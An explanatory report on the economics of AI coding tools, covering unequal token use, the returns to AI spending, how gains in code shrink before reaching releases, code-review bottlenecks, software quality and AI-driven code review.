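METR's trials probably missed many of the engineers who run several agents at once, but the companies that sell and monitor AI tools keep detailed records of these engineers' use. The records show enormous differences in how much AI people use. It is harder to tell whether the heaviest users also deliver far more software and, if they do, whether their AI spending is the cause.

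### How unequal AI use is

Topoleski's post on Cursor's website, *CFOs and the new economics of AI*, cites both the 46-fold figure from the company's spring 2026 report and a smaller gap in merged pull requests. Developers at the 99th percentile merged 15 times as many a week as the median active pull request author. Gergely Orosz gives the line counts behind the 46-fold figure. The median Cursor user generates about 700 lines a week, a user at the 90th percentile about 9,000, and the top 1% between 30,000 and 40,000.

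A gap in AI-written lines among users of one tool doesn't measure a gap in their productivity. Suppose two engineers each ship 1,000 lines a week. Cursor writes 920 of the first engineer's lines and 20 of the second's, and the second engineer writes the rest by hand or with Claude Code. Cursor's records would show a 46-fold gap between two people with the same output. Orosz also asks whether the top 1% are mostly starting new projects, avoiding ready-made libraries, or using up tokens to climb an internal leaderboard.

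The 15-fold gap in pull requests is more informative, because a merged pull request is closer to finished software. But gaps of this size may not be new. In an older estimate, programmers at the 90th percentile produced 3.7 times as much as the median. If output follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, those at the 99th percentile already produced about 11 times the median. Measuring how much the gap has grown would require the same ratio for Cursor's users before they had AI.

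According to Topoleski, Cursor found similar concentration in spending, token use and AI-generated code, and measured it with the Gini coefficient, which ranges from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. The Gini is the average difference between pairs of people divided by twice the mean. For five engineers who finish 1, 2, 2, 5 and 20 tasks, the average difference over all 25 pairings (each engineer with every engineer, herself included) is 6.56 tasks. Twice the mean is 12, so the Gini is 0.55. If a quarter of users spent equal amounts and the rest spent nothing, the Gini for spending would be 0.75.

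Hollick reports from later data that the top 10% of Cursor users consumed nearly two thirds of all tokens over four weeks. That share implies a Gini coefficient of at least about 0.57 (0.67 minus 0.10), and differences within the two groups raise it further.

Topoleski points out that spending, token use and AI-generated code are more unequal among Cursor's users than income is in any country, as measured by the Gini coefficient. The comparison is misleading, because income statistics usually count what people earn from every source over a whole year. Cursor's data cover only one tool and include people who rarely open it, which makes usage look more unequal. Cursor also earns more when customers use more AI, so it has reason to present its heaviest users as the ones to imitate.

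### What the tokens pay for

Engineers who use ten times as many tokens do not get ten times as much code. In a report on the first half of 2026, Jellyfish found that 96% of tokens were cache reads, in which the agent rereads stored parts of the project. Code the model wrote made up 0.4%. Storing and rereading text accounted for about 83% of the bill, and generated output for 16%.

At Anthropic's prices for its Opus models, rereading stored text costs $0.50 per million tokens. An agent that loads 40,000 tokens of instructions and code and rereads them 100 times during a task uses 4 million tokens, which cost $2. Writing 15,000 tokens costs about $0.38. An engineer can therefore multiply her token use without getting any more code if she lets one conversation run for hours or loads far more of the project than a task needs. One founder told Gergely Orosz about an employee who spent about $10,000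 in a week because of a caching mistake.

The number of tokens also depends on the model. Opus 4.7 had the same price per token as Opus 4.6, but Jellyfish found that the same workload cost 40% more, because the new model divides text into more tokens. Users' actual costs rose less, by about 15% for heavy users and 21% for light ones.

### Estimating the output elasticity of spending

Jellyfish's *Is "tokenmaxxing" cost effective?* (2026) compares AI use with merged pull requests for 12,000 developers at 200 companies in the first quarter of 2026. ("Tokenmaxxing" is industry slang for using as many tokens as possible.) The median developer used about 51 million tokens a month, worth $52 at Anthropic's list prices, and the developer at the 90th percentile used about 380 million, worth $691.

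Two points are enough for a rough estimate of the exponent b in output = A × x^b. Since A cancels out when one compares two groups, taking logarithms gives

b = ln(ratio of outputs) / ln(ratio of inputs)

In WorkOS's interview *Nicholas Arcolano on why 10x the tokens buys only 2x the output* (2026), Jellyfish's head of research said that the top 10% of engineers are about twice as productive as the median and use ten times the tokens. These figures give a b of about 0.30. However, Jellyfish's published tenfold figure is for tokens per pull request, which rise from 7 million for the median developer to 69 million for the top tenth. Developers who merge twice as many pull requests, with ten times the tokens per pull request, use about 20 times as many tokens in total, which lowers b to 0.23.

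Comparing the lowest usage tier with the highest gives a lower value. Merged pull requests rise from 0.77 to 2.15 a week, or 2.79 times, while the cost of each one rises from $0.28 to $89.32, or 319 times, so total spending rises about 890 times (2.79 × 319). The two pairs of figures come from slightly different groups of developers, so it is safer to use spending and output figures from the same group. Developers in the lowest fifth by spending used $3 of tokens in the quarter and merged 11 pull requests, while those in the highest fifth used $1,822 and merged 23.

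| Comparison | Output ratio | Input ratio | Calculation | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth and median, as Arcolano put it | 2 | 10 | 0.69 / 2.30 | 0.30 |
| The same, with tokens per pull request | 2 | 20 | 0.69 / 3.00 | 0.23 |
| Lowest and highest usage tiers | 2.79 | 890 | 1.03 / 6.79 | 0.15 |
| Lowest and highest fifths by spending | 2.09 | 607 | 0.74 / 6.41 | 0.12 |

All four values are far below 1, so on this evidence output grows proportionally much less than spending. The 12 extra pull requests in the last row cost $1,819, or about $152 each.

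The last two rows are weak evidence of diminishing returns, though, because someone who uses $3 of tokens in three months does nearly all her work by hand, including her 11 pull requests. Suppose every engineer merges 11 by hand and each $152 of tokens adds one more. The return on tokens would never diminish, yet comparing $3 with $1,822 would still give a b of 0.12. Showing whether the return falls requires data from spending levels in between.

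### Where the extra return disappears

Jellyfish's report on the first half of 2026 divided Cursor users at 324 companies into fifths by token use and calculated how many more pull requests there were per extra million tokens from each fifth to the next.

| Step | Extra pull requests per extra million tokens |
|---|---|
| First 0.7 million tokens | almost 11 |
| Later steps up to the third fifth | well under 1 |
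| Third fifth to fourth | below zero |
| Fourth fifth to top | a small positive return |

Almost all the gains come at the beginning, which wouldn't happen if each extra token added the same amount of output to what engineers write by hand. The figure of 11 is probably too high, since it seems to count everything the lightest users merged as a gain from tokens, including work they could have done without AI. Extra tokens are unlikely to reduce output, so the negative step is more plausibly because people in the fourth quintile have different jobs or waste more tokens than those in the third.

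The uptick among the heaviest users matters because proponents of heavy spending expect returns to improve there. Output is super-linear only if b, the return on an extra million tokens divided by the average return per million used so far, exceeds 1. The lightest users merged about 8 pull requests (0.7 × 11), and output changed little after that. Users in the fourth fifth consumed about 6.5 million tokens each, so they averaged roughly 1.2 pull requests per million. The return on an extra million was well under 1, which is below that average, so output was rising again among the heaviest users but less than in proportion to tokens.

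The average for the top fifth could hide a small group that has passed some threshold and gets much better returns. According to WorkOS, 2% of the engineers Jellyfish tracks use 500 million tokens a week, running many agents with little supervision. Below them are people who run several agents but watch each one, and at the bottom are people who still use AI as elaborate autocomplete. Jellyfish's August 2026 update, which covers 276,000 engineers at more than 1,300 companies, also found that output levels off in the highest tenths by token use, but it does not report the top 2% separately.

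Pull requests also differ in size, and heavy users may merge larger ones. The top tenth of users consume 20 times as many tokens as the median user and merge twice as many pull requests, so each of their pull requests would have to be worth ten times as much for b to reach 1. Cursor's median pull request more than doubled in size during 2026, so some correction is reasonable, but a factor of ten would be a very large one. Jellyfish adds that counts of merged pull requests leave out prototypes and other exploratory work, which may be useful even though the engineer throws the code away.

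Preparation seems to raise the return. Jellyfish found that each doubling of the effort a team put into instructions and background files for its agents was associated with about 29% more merged pull requests per developer (an elasticity of 0.37). In companies that keep their code in one or a few places, more AI use was associated with up to four times the output, while in the most fragmented codebases it was associated with slightly less. These are correlations too, and well-run teams may simply be better at everything. Jellyfish sells software that tracks token costs and AI's effect on teams, so it benefits when managers worry about spending badly.

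### Heavy users were ahead before they used much AI

All the elasticities so far are based on the assumption that heavy users' extra output comes from their extra tokens. Harding, who runs the code-measurement company GitClear, tested that assumption in *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (2026) by following the same people over time. The paper covers 2,172 developer-weeks (one developer's work in one week) at commercial companies between September and December 2025. Harding used records from Cursor, Copilot and Claude Code to sort the weeks by how much AI the developer had used.

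According to Harding, heavier users produced 4 to 10 times as much as non-users, depending on the measure. One measure, Diff Delta, is GitClear's own estimate of how much lasting change a developer makes to the code. The last row of the table, reported in LeadDev's *AI doesn't create great developers, it amplifies them* (2026), compares developers with themselves a year earlier.

| | Non-users | Regular users | Power users |
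|---|---|---|---|
| Commits a week | 4.3 | 22.5 | 61 |
| Diff Delta a week | 221 | 938 | 3,084 |
| Lines a week rewritten or deleted soon after writing | 9 | 87 | 173 |
| Change in median Diff Delta over a year | −2% | +12% | +81% |

Averaging commits and Diff Delta, Harding found that regular users produced 4.2 times as much as non-users but only 25% more than they had a year before. If non-users' output stayed the same, regular users already produced about 3.4 times as much as non-users in 2024 (4.2 divided by 1.25). On a logarithmic scale, the year's improvement accounts for about 16% of the gap.

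Several things explain the rest. Senior engineers often adopt new tools early. Startups adopt AI faster than large companies, and the median startup developer makes 89% more lasting changes than the median developer at a large company. People also use more AI in weeks when they have few meetings and a lot to build. That makes even the 25% gain doubtful, because it may compare a busy week in 2025 with an ordinary one in 2024. But many regular users probably had some AI help in 2024, so their gain over working without AI could be larger than 25%.

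DX, another company that measures engineering teams, found a similar discrepancy. In its *AI-assisted engineering Q1 impact report* (2026), daily AI users merge a median of 2.4 pull requests a week and non-users merge 1.5, a difference of 60%. But when DX followed developers from November 2024 to February 2026, throughput rose by only 10% to 15%.

A rough correction shows how much selection could matter. If only 16% of the twofold gap between Jellyfish's top tenth and its median developer came from AI, the extra tokens would have raised output by about 11%, and the elasticity would fall from 0.23 to about 0.04. Jellyfish and GitClear sort people differently, so the 0.04 figure is only illustrative.

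The 81% figure for power users is the most favourable to the popular claim. They were already far ahead and appear to have gained the most. But Harding warns that the group is too small for a statistically reliable result. Regular users also rewrote or deleted lines soon after writing them at 9.4 times the rate of non-users, more than twice the gap in output.

### When a low elasticity still justifies heavy spending

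A sub-linear return can still be a good one, because tokens usually cost much less than the engineer who uses them. Cursor's ranking of AI models provides an example of a sub-linear return. Cursor gives every model the same coding tasks and records its score and average cost per task, so differences between users cannot distort the result. In the November 2026 ranking, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 63.7% at $6.54 a task, and Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5 scored 37.5% at $0.31. Gemini 4 Neon cost 21 times as much and scored 1.7 times as high, an elasticity of about 0.17.

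Suppose the score is the share of tasks a model completes, and each attempt takes 10 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, or about $16.70. Adding the model's price and dividing by the success rate gives about $45 per finished task with Haiku and $36 with Gemini. Gemini is therefore cheaper per finished task, even though its price is higher by a much larger proportion than its score. But price is not a reliable guide to quality. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, for example, cost $10.51 a task and scored 56.5%, below Gemini 4 Neon. Cursor also has an interest in the ranking, because it sells access to these models and its owner, SpaceX, makes the Grok models in it.

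On a podcast in March 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the best-known case for heavy AI spending. Buntz (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO says elite engineers and AI researchers should spend at least $250K* that Huang imagined an engineer who earns $500,000 a year. He said he would be furious if she used only $5,000 of tokens and that she should use at least $250,000. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he'd be "deeply alarmed"* quotes him comparing such a low-spending engineer to a chip designer who insists on paper and pencil instead of design software.

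The elasticities can be used to test his numbers. Going from $5,000 to $250,000 multiplies her token spending by 50 and raises the total cost of employing her by 49%, from $505,000 to $750,000. The second column of the table gives the resulting growth in output, and the third gives what her output must be worth per year for the last dollar spent on tokens to pay for itself. At $250,000, using 1% more tokens costs $2,500 and raises output by b%, so her output must be worth at least $250,000 divided by b.

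| b | Output at $250,000, compared with $5,000 | Value of yearly output at which the last dollar pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.2 times | $6.3 million |
| 0.12 | 1.6 times | $2.1 million |
| 0.23 | 2.5 times | $1.1 million |
| 0.30 | 3.2 times | $0.8 million |

The move beats staying at $5,000 if b is 0.12 or higher, because her output then grows by more than 49%, but not if b is 0.04. Huang could therefore be right about very well-paid engineers even though output rises far less than proportionally with spending, provided that selection does not explain most of the measured return. The third column sets a stricter test, and if b is 0.12, a budget between the two figures would be better for most engineers.

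The table also extrapolates far beyond the data. A user at the 90th percentile in Jellyfish's first-quarter study spent about $8,300 a year, and Huang's figure is 30 times that. Arcolano told WorkOS that about 0.5% of the engineers Jellyfish tracks spend as much on tokens as they earn. Nvidia sells the chips that run most AI models, and *Nvidia's Jensen Huang thinks $1 trillion won't be enough* (Angelo, 2026) reports the idea of paying engineers partly in tokens alongside Huang's forecast of demand for AI computing.

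Jellyfish offers managers a rule based on revenue. It defines the net value of a user's work as

(revenue per pull request − token cost per pull request) × pull requests merged

and compares the five usage groups at different levels of revenue. When a pull request brings in less than $37, the lightest users create the most value. Between $37 and $69 the middle fifth does best, and above $69 the heaviest does. At $15, the heaviest users lose money.

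These thresholds are low compared with what companies already pay developers per pull request. Jellyfish puts a junior developer's salary in the United States at about $12,500 a month. At 2.15 merged pull requests a week, that is more than $1,300 in salary for each one. A company that considers such a developer worth employing must value an average pull request at well above $69, so by this rule nearly every company should spend heavily on AI for everyone. That conclusion assumes that an ordinary user given the top fifth's tokens would match the top fifth's output, which the GitClear data make doubtful.

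Topoleski supports spending with company-level evidence. Using Cursor data, the consultancy BCG found that median revenue growth was 16.5% a year among companies in the top fifth by token use and 5.1% in the bottom fifth. Fast-growing companies also start more projects and have more money to spend, so growth may cause token use as well as result from it.

### Spending caps

Uber had used up its AI budget for the year by April 2026, according to its chief technology officer, before it could settle whether the extra spending was worthwhile. Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reported in June that Uber now limits each employee to $1,500 a month per AI coding tool. Willison (2026), in *3rd June 2026*, assumes that an engineer uses two tools and calculates a ceiling of $36,000 a year, about 11% of the $330,000 median pay for an Uber software engineer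 in the United States, compared with Huang's 50%.

At a typical company, a cap of $1,500 a month would affect only the few percent of engineers who spend the most. In May 2026 the average user in Jellyfish's data spent $248, more than half spent under $100, and a user at the 99th percentile spent $2,452. Averages are least accurate for the returns of the engineers a cap would affect. If most of them waste tokens, the cap saves money with little loss of output, but it could also stop the rare engineer who uses tokens unusually productively.

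Uber's weekly agent requests grew 9.4 times between February and August, while its total AI spending has been roughly stable since April, according to a blog post by the company. With one model held fixed, to separate Uber's own savings from changes in the models, the cost of 1,000 requests fell by almost 34% from its peak. *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026) lists some of Uber's methods, which include sending small tasks to cheaper models, limiting interactive sessions to 400,000 tokens, showing engineers the running cost, and keeping stored text for an hour instead of five minutes, because engineers often pause for more than five minutes.

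Uber's figures count requests rather than finished software, so they do not give an elasticity of output with respect to AI spending. Spending is also a poor measure of how much work the agents do, since the same budget paid for far more requests in August than in April. Uber also has an interest in showing that its costs are under control.

*Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta and the telecoms company AT&T have also imposed limits, and that Amazon has scrapped a leaderboard of staff AI use. A uniform cap makes sense if engineers get similar returns from their tokens. Cognition, the startup behind the coding agent Devin, is betting that they do not. It plans to let only the engineers who use tokens most efficiently spend heavily, according to The Information's *Cognition's Plan to Limit Tokenmaxxing to the Most Efficient Engineers*. At a b of 0.23, an engineer who receives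 ten times a colleague's tokens produces only 1.7 times as much unless she is also more skilled.

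## How much of the extra code becomes released software

Much of the evidence on heavy AI users counts merged pull requests, which are two stages short of a release. If AI speeds up only the writing of code, the rest of the work limits how much sooner software reaches its users. The computer architect Gene Amdahl described this kind of limit in 1967, for programs of which only one part can run on several processors at once. If a share p of the work becomes k times as fast, the whole becomes

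1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

times as fast. Suppose a feature takes 100 hours, of which coding takes 30, and AI makes coding ten times as fast. The feature now takes 73 hours (70 + 3), so the whole process is about 1.37 times as fast.

| Coding's share of the work | Coding twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 times | 1.37 times | 1.43 times |
| 80% | 1.67 times | 3.57 times | 5 times |

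People who agree about how good a tool is can therefore still expect very different results from it. Bain puts writing and testing code at 25% to 35% of the development process, well below Tido Carriero's figure of 80% of the budget.

Amdahl's law assumes that the other work stays the same. AI may shorten that work, for example by drafting release notes, or lengthen it. If the AI-written code needs ten more hours of review, the feature takes 83 hours and the process is only 1.2 times as fast.

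### Why a gain shrinks at each stage

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed the O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, making a product takes several tasks, and a failure in any one of them ruins the product. If ten tasks each succeed 95% of the time, about 60% of the products work. Making one of the ten tasks perfect raises that only to 63%.

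Demirer and colleagues apply this logic to the six stages from lines of code to releases. Each stage combines two inputs: the output of the stage before, and the effort that people or AI tools put in at that stage. Two numbers, θ and σ, describe how they combine. θ is roughly the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it receives 1% more from the stage before. σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is close to zero, the inputs are needed in fixed proportions. If every pull request needs an hour of a reviewer's time, extra pull requests add nothing without extra reviewing. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

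If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, and people put the same effort as before into the next stage, the next stage's output is multiplied by

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If, for illustration, θ is 0.5 and AI produces ten times the code, then A^ρ is 0.001, the bracketed term is 0.5005, and output at the next stage rises by about 26%.

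Producing even more code would hardly help. When σ is below 1, A^ρ shrinks towards zero as A grows, so the gain approaches a limit of (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)). The table shows how much the limit depends on σ when θ is 0.5.

| σ | Next stage's output with ten times the code | Limit with unlimited code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 times | 1.26 times |
| 0.5 | 1.82 times | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 2.55 times | 8 times |
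| 1 | 3.16 times | none |

With σ at 0.5, the formula becomes 1/(θ/A + 1 − θ), which is Amdahl's law with θ as coding's share of the work. The estimate of 0.25 therefore implies smaller gains than Amdahl's law does. Amdahl's law assumes that engineers who save time on coding use it for the rest of the work on the next feature, whereas the formula holds effort at the next stage fixed. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that developers would reallocate their time in practice, and say they held it fixed because the full problem has no simple solution.

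More effort at the next stage raises the limit on output. In the example, if reviewers put in twice the effort, ten times the code yields about 2.5 times the output instead of 1.26 times. AI that lets each reviewer check twice as much has the same effect. A higher σ would also raise output. For example, an agent might write five versions of a change and let automated tests choose the best, so that extra code replaces some of the reviewer's work.

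Where AI enters the chain also matters, because a gain at a late stage has fewer stages left to pass through. With the values that best fit the data (θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25), ten times as many lines of code lead to about 9% more releases, while doubling the number of pull requests leads to about 25% more.

### From 17 times the lines to 1.3 times the releases

Demirer and colleagues measured the gain at each stage 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted a tool, using the same matched comparison as for commits. They count each repository a developer works in as a project. The fifth column shows the sum of the three gains as a multiple of the earlier output, and the last shows each stage's total gain divided by the previous stage's.

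| Stage | Autocomplete | Sync agents | Async agents | All tools together | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 17.3 times | |
| Files | 51% | 187% | 52% | 3.9 times | 18% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 2.8 times | 62% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 2.5 times | 83% |
| Projects | 14% | 26% | 14% | 1.5 times | 36% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | none | 1.3 times | 58% |

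Async agents, which open pull requests but can't publish releases, raise pull requests by more than commits and add nothing in the last row.

Part of the steep fall from lines to files may have little to do with bottlenecks, because AI tends to write longer code than people do, which inflates the line count without adding anything useful. Demirer and colleagues accept that this may affect the first two rows, but point out that it can't inflate a count of commits or releases. The gains also shrink for autocomplete, where the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion.

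The researchers estimated σ from autocomplete alone, because autocomplete acts only on the first stage. They chose the values of θ and σ that best reproduced autocomplete's gains at the five later stages, then applied those values to agents. Working through the formula stage by stage gives these predictions.

| Stage | Autocomplete, predicted | Autocomplete, measured | Sync agents, predicted | Sync agents, measured |
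|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 54% | 51% | 58% | 187% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% | 32% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% | 20% | 65% |
| Projects | 13% | 14% | 13% | 26% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% | 9% | 20% |

The predictions for autocomplete are close, as expected when two adjustable numbers are fitted to five points. Sync agents do two to three times better than predicted, which suggests that they help at later stages too. This is the best evidence in the data that newer tools loosen the limit. If AI only added lines of code, an engineer with 46 times as many lines as an identical colleague would publish about 9% more releases.

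The release figures are the least certain. They could include only people who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, a minority of the sample. The gain also varied by tool, from 29% for Claude Code users to about 1% for users of GitHub's sync agent and close to zero for Codex users. Releases rose gradually after adoption, and code written today may ship weeks or months later (Quartz, 2026), so a longer follow-up might find a larger gain.

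Releases may also be getting larger. If the number of pull requests rises to 2.5 times its earlier level and the number of releases to 1.3 times, each release contains about 1.9 times as many pull requests on average. A team that publishes on the first of every month would show no gain in releases however much it improved the product. If the added pull requests were as useful as the old ones, the gain in output would be closer to 2.5 times than 1.3.

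### More apps, but no more use

Usage is one check on whether the extra software is valuable. Demirer and colleagues counted new applications on four marketplaces and added up how much people used each month's new applications in the applications' first three months. They measured use by ratings on Apple's App Store and by downloads on Google Play and the Chrome Web Store, which offers browser extensions.

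New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. After a long decline, new Google Play apps reached a low of about 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

Total use of new releases did not rise in any of the three stores where Demirer and colleagues could measure it. The share of iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. They conclude that most of the added apps are not reaching many users.

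This is somewhat too strong for the iPhone. If monthly releases rise from 40,000 to 100,000 while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number of apps that find a small audience still rises from 8,400 to 14,000. These apps could suit their users better than the ones they replaced without increasing total use, since people have limited time for their phones.

Flat usage can also reflect crowding. Search results and recommendations have limited room, so more apps of the same quality would each get less attention. Demirer and colleagues say they cannot distinguish this from a fall in quality. Either way, marketplace data provide little evidence about a company that adds features to a product its customers already use.

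### What happened inside companies

Public repositories and app stores leave out most company software. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) fills much of this gap with records from Jellyfish's customers. The August version covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, and links the code engineers submit to the tasks their firms complete.

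The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton compared the change in a firm after adoption with the change over the same period in firms that adopted later or not at all. The comparison is fair if the firms would have followed similar paths without the tools. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilot projects took, which should have little to do with how fast a firm was growing.

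After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose 30%, commits 20% and pull requests 23%. The older assistants had smaller effects, and only their 9% gain in commits was statistically significant. The gains from agents are smaller than those on GitHub partly because the figures cover everyone at firms that adopted agents, including engineers who never used them.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting closed issues and epics in Jira, a task-tracking program. A firm closes an issue once the code is running in its product, and an epic once a whole feature or project is complete. Neither count rose significantly, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than 12% from agents. To test whether issues had become larger, they trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each one. The average predicted time did not change. This answers the objection about larger releases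 for company software, except where engineers deliver a fuller solution to an issue with the same description.

A newer version of the paper, dated 14 November, gives a more favourable result. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) reports the newer version's main figures. The table's review figures for the August version come from an Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026).

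| After firms adopted agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Issues resolved | no significant change | +13.7%, borderline significance |
| Time in review | +49% (until merged) | +56.1% (until approved) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

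The November estimate for resolved issues is higher than the August paper's upper bound of 12%, so that bound no longer holds for agents. Pass-through from pull requests to finished issues is about 38% in the November figures (13.7 divided by 35.7). On GitHub, pass-through from pull requests to releases was about 31% for sync agents (20 divided by 65). About two thirds of the gain therefore disappeared after the pull request in both cases, although the software and the measures differed. Woodruff points out, though, that firms that pay for Jellyfish's analytics may be better organised than most.

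### The queue at code review

Chen and Stratton trace the loss to code review. In the August data, the share of pull requests for which reviewers asked for changes nearly doubled, and the share of workers who reviewed code rose 14%. By November, the researchers estimated that firms had cut coding labour by 22.7% and raised review labour by 43.4%.

A small rise in pull requests can make the review queue much longer. Suppose a reviewer can handle ten pull requests a day and receives seven, arriving at irregular times. Under the standard assumptions of queueing theory, a pull request takes an average of 1/(10 − 7), or a third, of a day to get through review. If 23% more arrive, it takes about 0.7 of a day, more than twice as long. The reviewer still keeps up and finishes 23% more reviews.

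Longer waits alone would therefore delay software without reducing how much a firm finishes each month. The loss of output needs another explanation, such as reviewers sending back more work or engineers spending coding time on review. Chen and Stratton's figures show signs of both. Woodruff adds that reviews take 58.5% longer once a reviewer has started, which the queue can't explain.

Firms can't easily fix this by hiring. In the November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. A new engineer may need months to learn it, which is consistent with Brooks's law.

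*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a business software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company set no limit on AI spending. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The paper attributes a gain of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase happened across all developers at once in early 2026, so it is unclear how much of it AI caused. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created in 2022 or later. In older ones, the gain was about 12% and not statistically significant.

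The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, and the company kept up by changing how it reviewed them.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment. Chen and Stratton's typical firm kept its standards and let a queue build up, while this company let much more code through with less human reading. Counting merged pull requests makes this company's response look far more productive, and would do so even if its code were worse.

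Other late stages besides review may also be under pressure. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* cites data on 28 million automated workflows from CircleCI, a company that runs builds and tests for software teams. Activity on engineers' separate branches was very high, but the flow of changes on main branches was flat or falling. The article also reports a June 2026 talk in which Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said that verification, review and security had replaced writing code as her team's bottlenecks. She said that more code also strains the systems that build and test it.

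### Defects and stability

If faster coding lowers quality, even a modest rise in releases could overstate the gain in useful software. The broadest evidence comes from surveys by DORA, a Google team that studies how organisations deliver software. According to *The bottleneck AI coding assistants moved rather than removed*, DORA's 2024 report associated a 25% increase in AI adoption with a 1.5% fall in delivery throughput and a 7.2% fall in delivery stability. In the 2025 report, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability.

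Scientific American reports that DORA's 2025 survey covered nearly 5,000 technology professionals. Of these, 90% used AI at work and more than 80% thought it had made them more productive. DORA relies on what people report about their own organisations, and organisations in trouble may have adopted AI to catch up. But the negative result for stability appeared in both years.

Records of actual work look less worrying. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly in Chen and Stratton's November data, and Sarkar found no significant change in reversals among organisations using Cursor's agent. He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that reversed earlier work fell slightly at the company they studied. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written pull request.

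These measures catch only problems that somebody notices and records soon. A reversal rate also falls whenever ordinary pull requests increase faster than reversals, as they did at that company. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones written by AI. Chen and Stratton have no data on outages, although one engineer they interviewed told them about outages caused by AI-generated commits and about a new rule requiring senior approval.

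Quality also depends on the tool. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and compared five agents on faults, later rewrites, reverts and other measures. On several measures, the agents differed more from one another than from human developers. An average for "AI code" may therefore reflect which agents a team uses.

The evidence does not show a sudden fall in quality, but problems that develop slowly, such as code that nobody on the team understands, are largely unmeasured. Steady bug counts could mean that the code has no more faults than before, or that reviewers are catching the extra ones, as Woodruff thinks. If so, the review queue is a result of keeping quality steady, and shortening it carelessly would let the faults through.

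### Could AI take over the reviewing?

The model's limit holds only while people have to do the later stages. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that people no longer have to review code. He contends that agents can serve every stated purpose of review at lower cost, and that mandatory human review of agents' code neither gives real assurance nor keeps pace with the volume. The drop in written comments at the company with the doubling target supports his second point.

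The evidence for the first point is weaker. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (March 2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those made by people. The adopted AI suggestions also increased the size and complexity of the code more than the adopted human ones did. Newer models may do better. In Chen and Stratton's August data, about 80% of firms used some AI review by March 2026, but AI wrote only 23.3% of the review comments.

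Jellyfish tested an AI reviewer, Cursor's Bugbot, on 18 of its own engineers. In the two months after they started using it, pull requests per developer rose from 11.4 to 23.9, and bugs per developer fell from 2.7 to 2.2. But the average pull request shrank from 1,481 lines to 268, so each developer submitted about 6,400 lines instead of 16,900. The engineers had mainly split their work into smaller pieces, which are easier to review, but the doubling in pull requests does not show that they produced twice as much software. The fall in bugs, from about 49 to 40 for the whole group, could easily be chance. In early 2026, the engineers who used Bugbot had a median cycle time of 17.8 hours, compared with 5.5 for colleagues who did not, probably because more pull requests were waiting for human reviewers.

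Many organisations are automating code review before deciding how to do it safely. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written, and 14% said they had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

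An agent that misunderstood a task when writing the code may misunderstand it in the same way when reviewing it. In terms of Kremer's theory, a second check helps more when its failures are independent of the first check's. If a writer and a reviewer each miss 10% of faults independently, 1% get through, but if they miss the same ones, 10% do.

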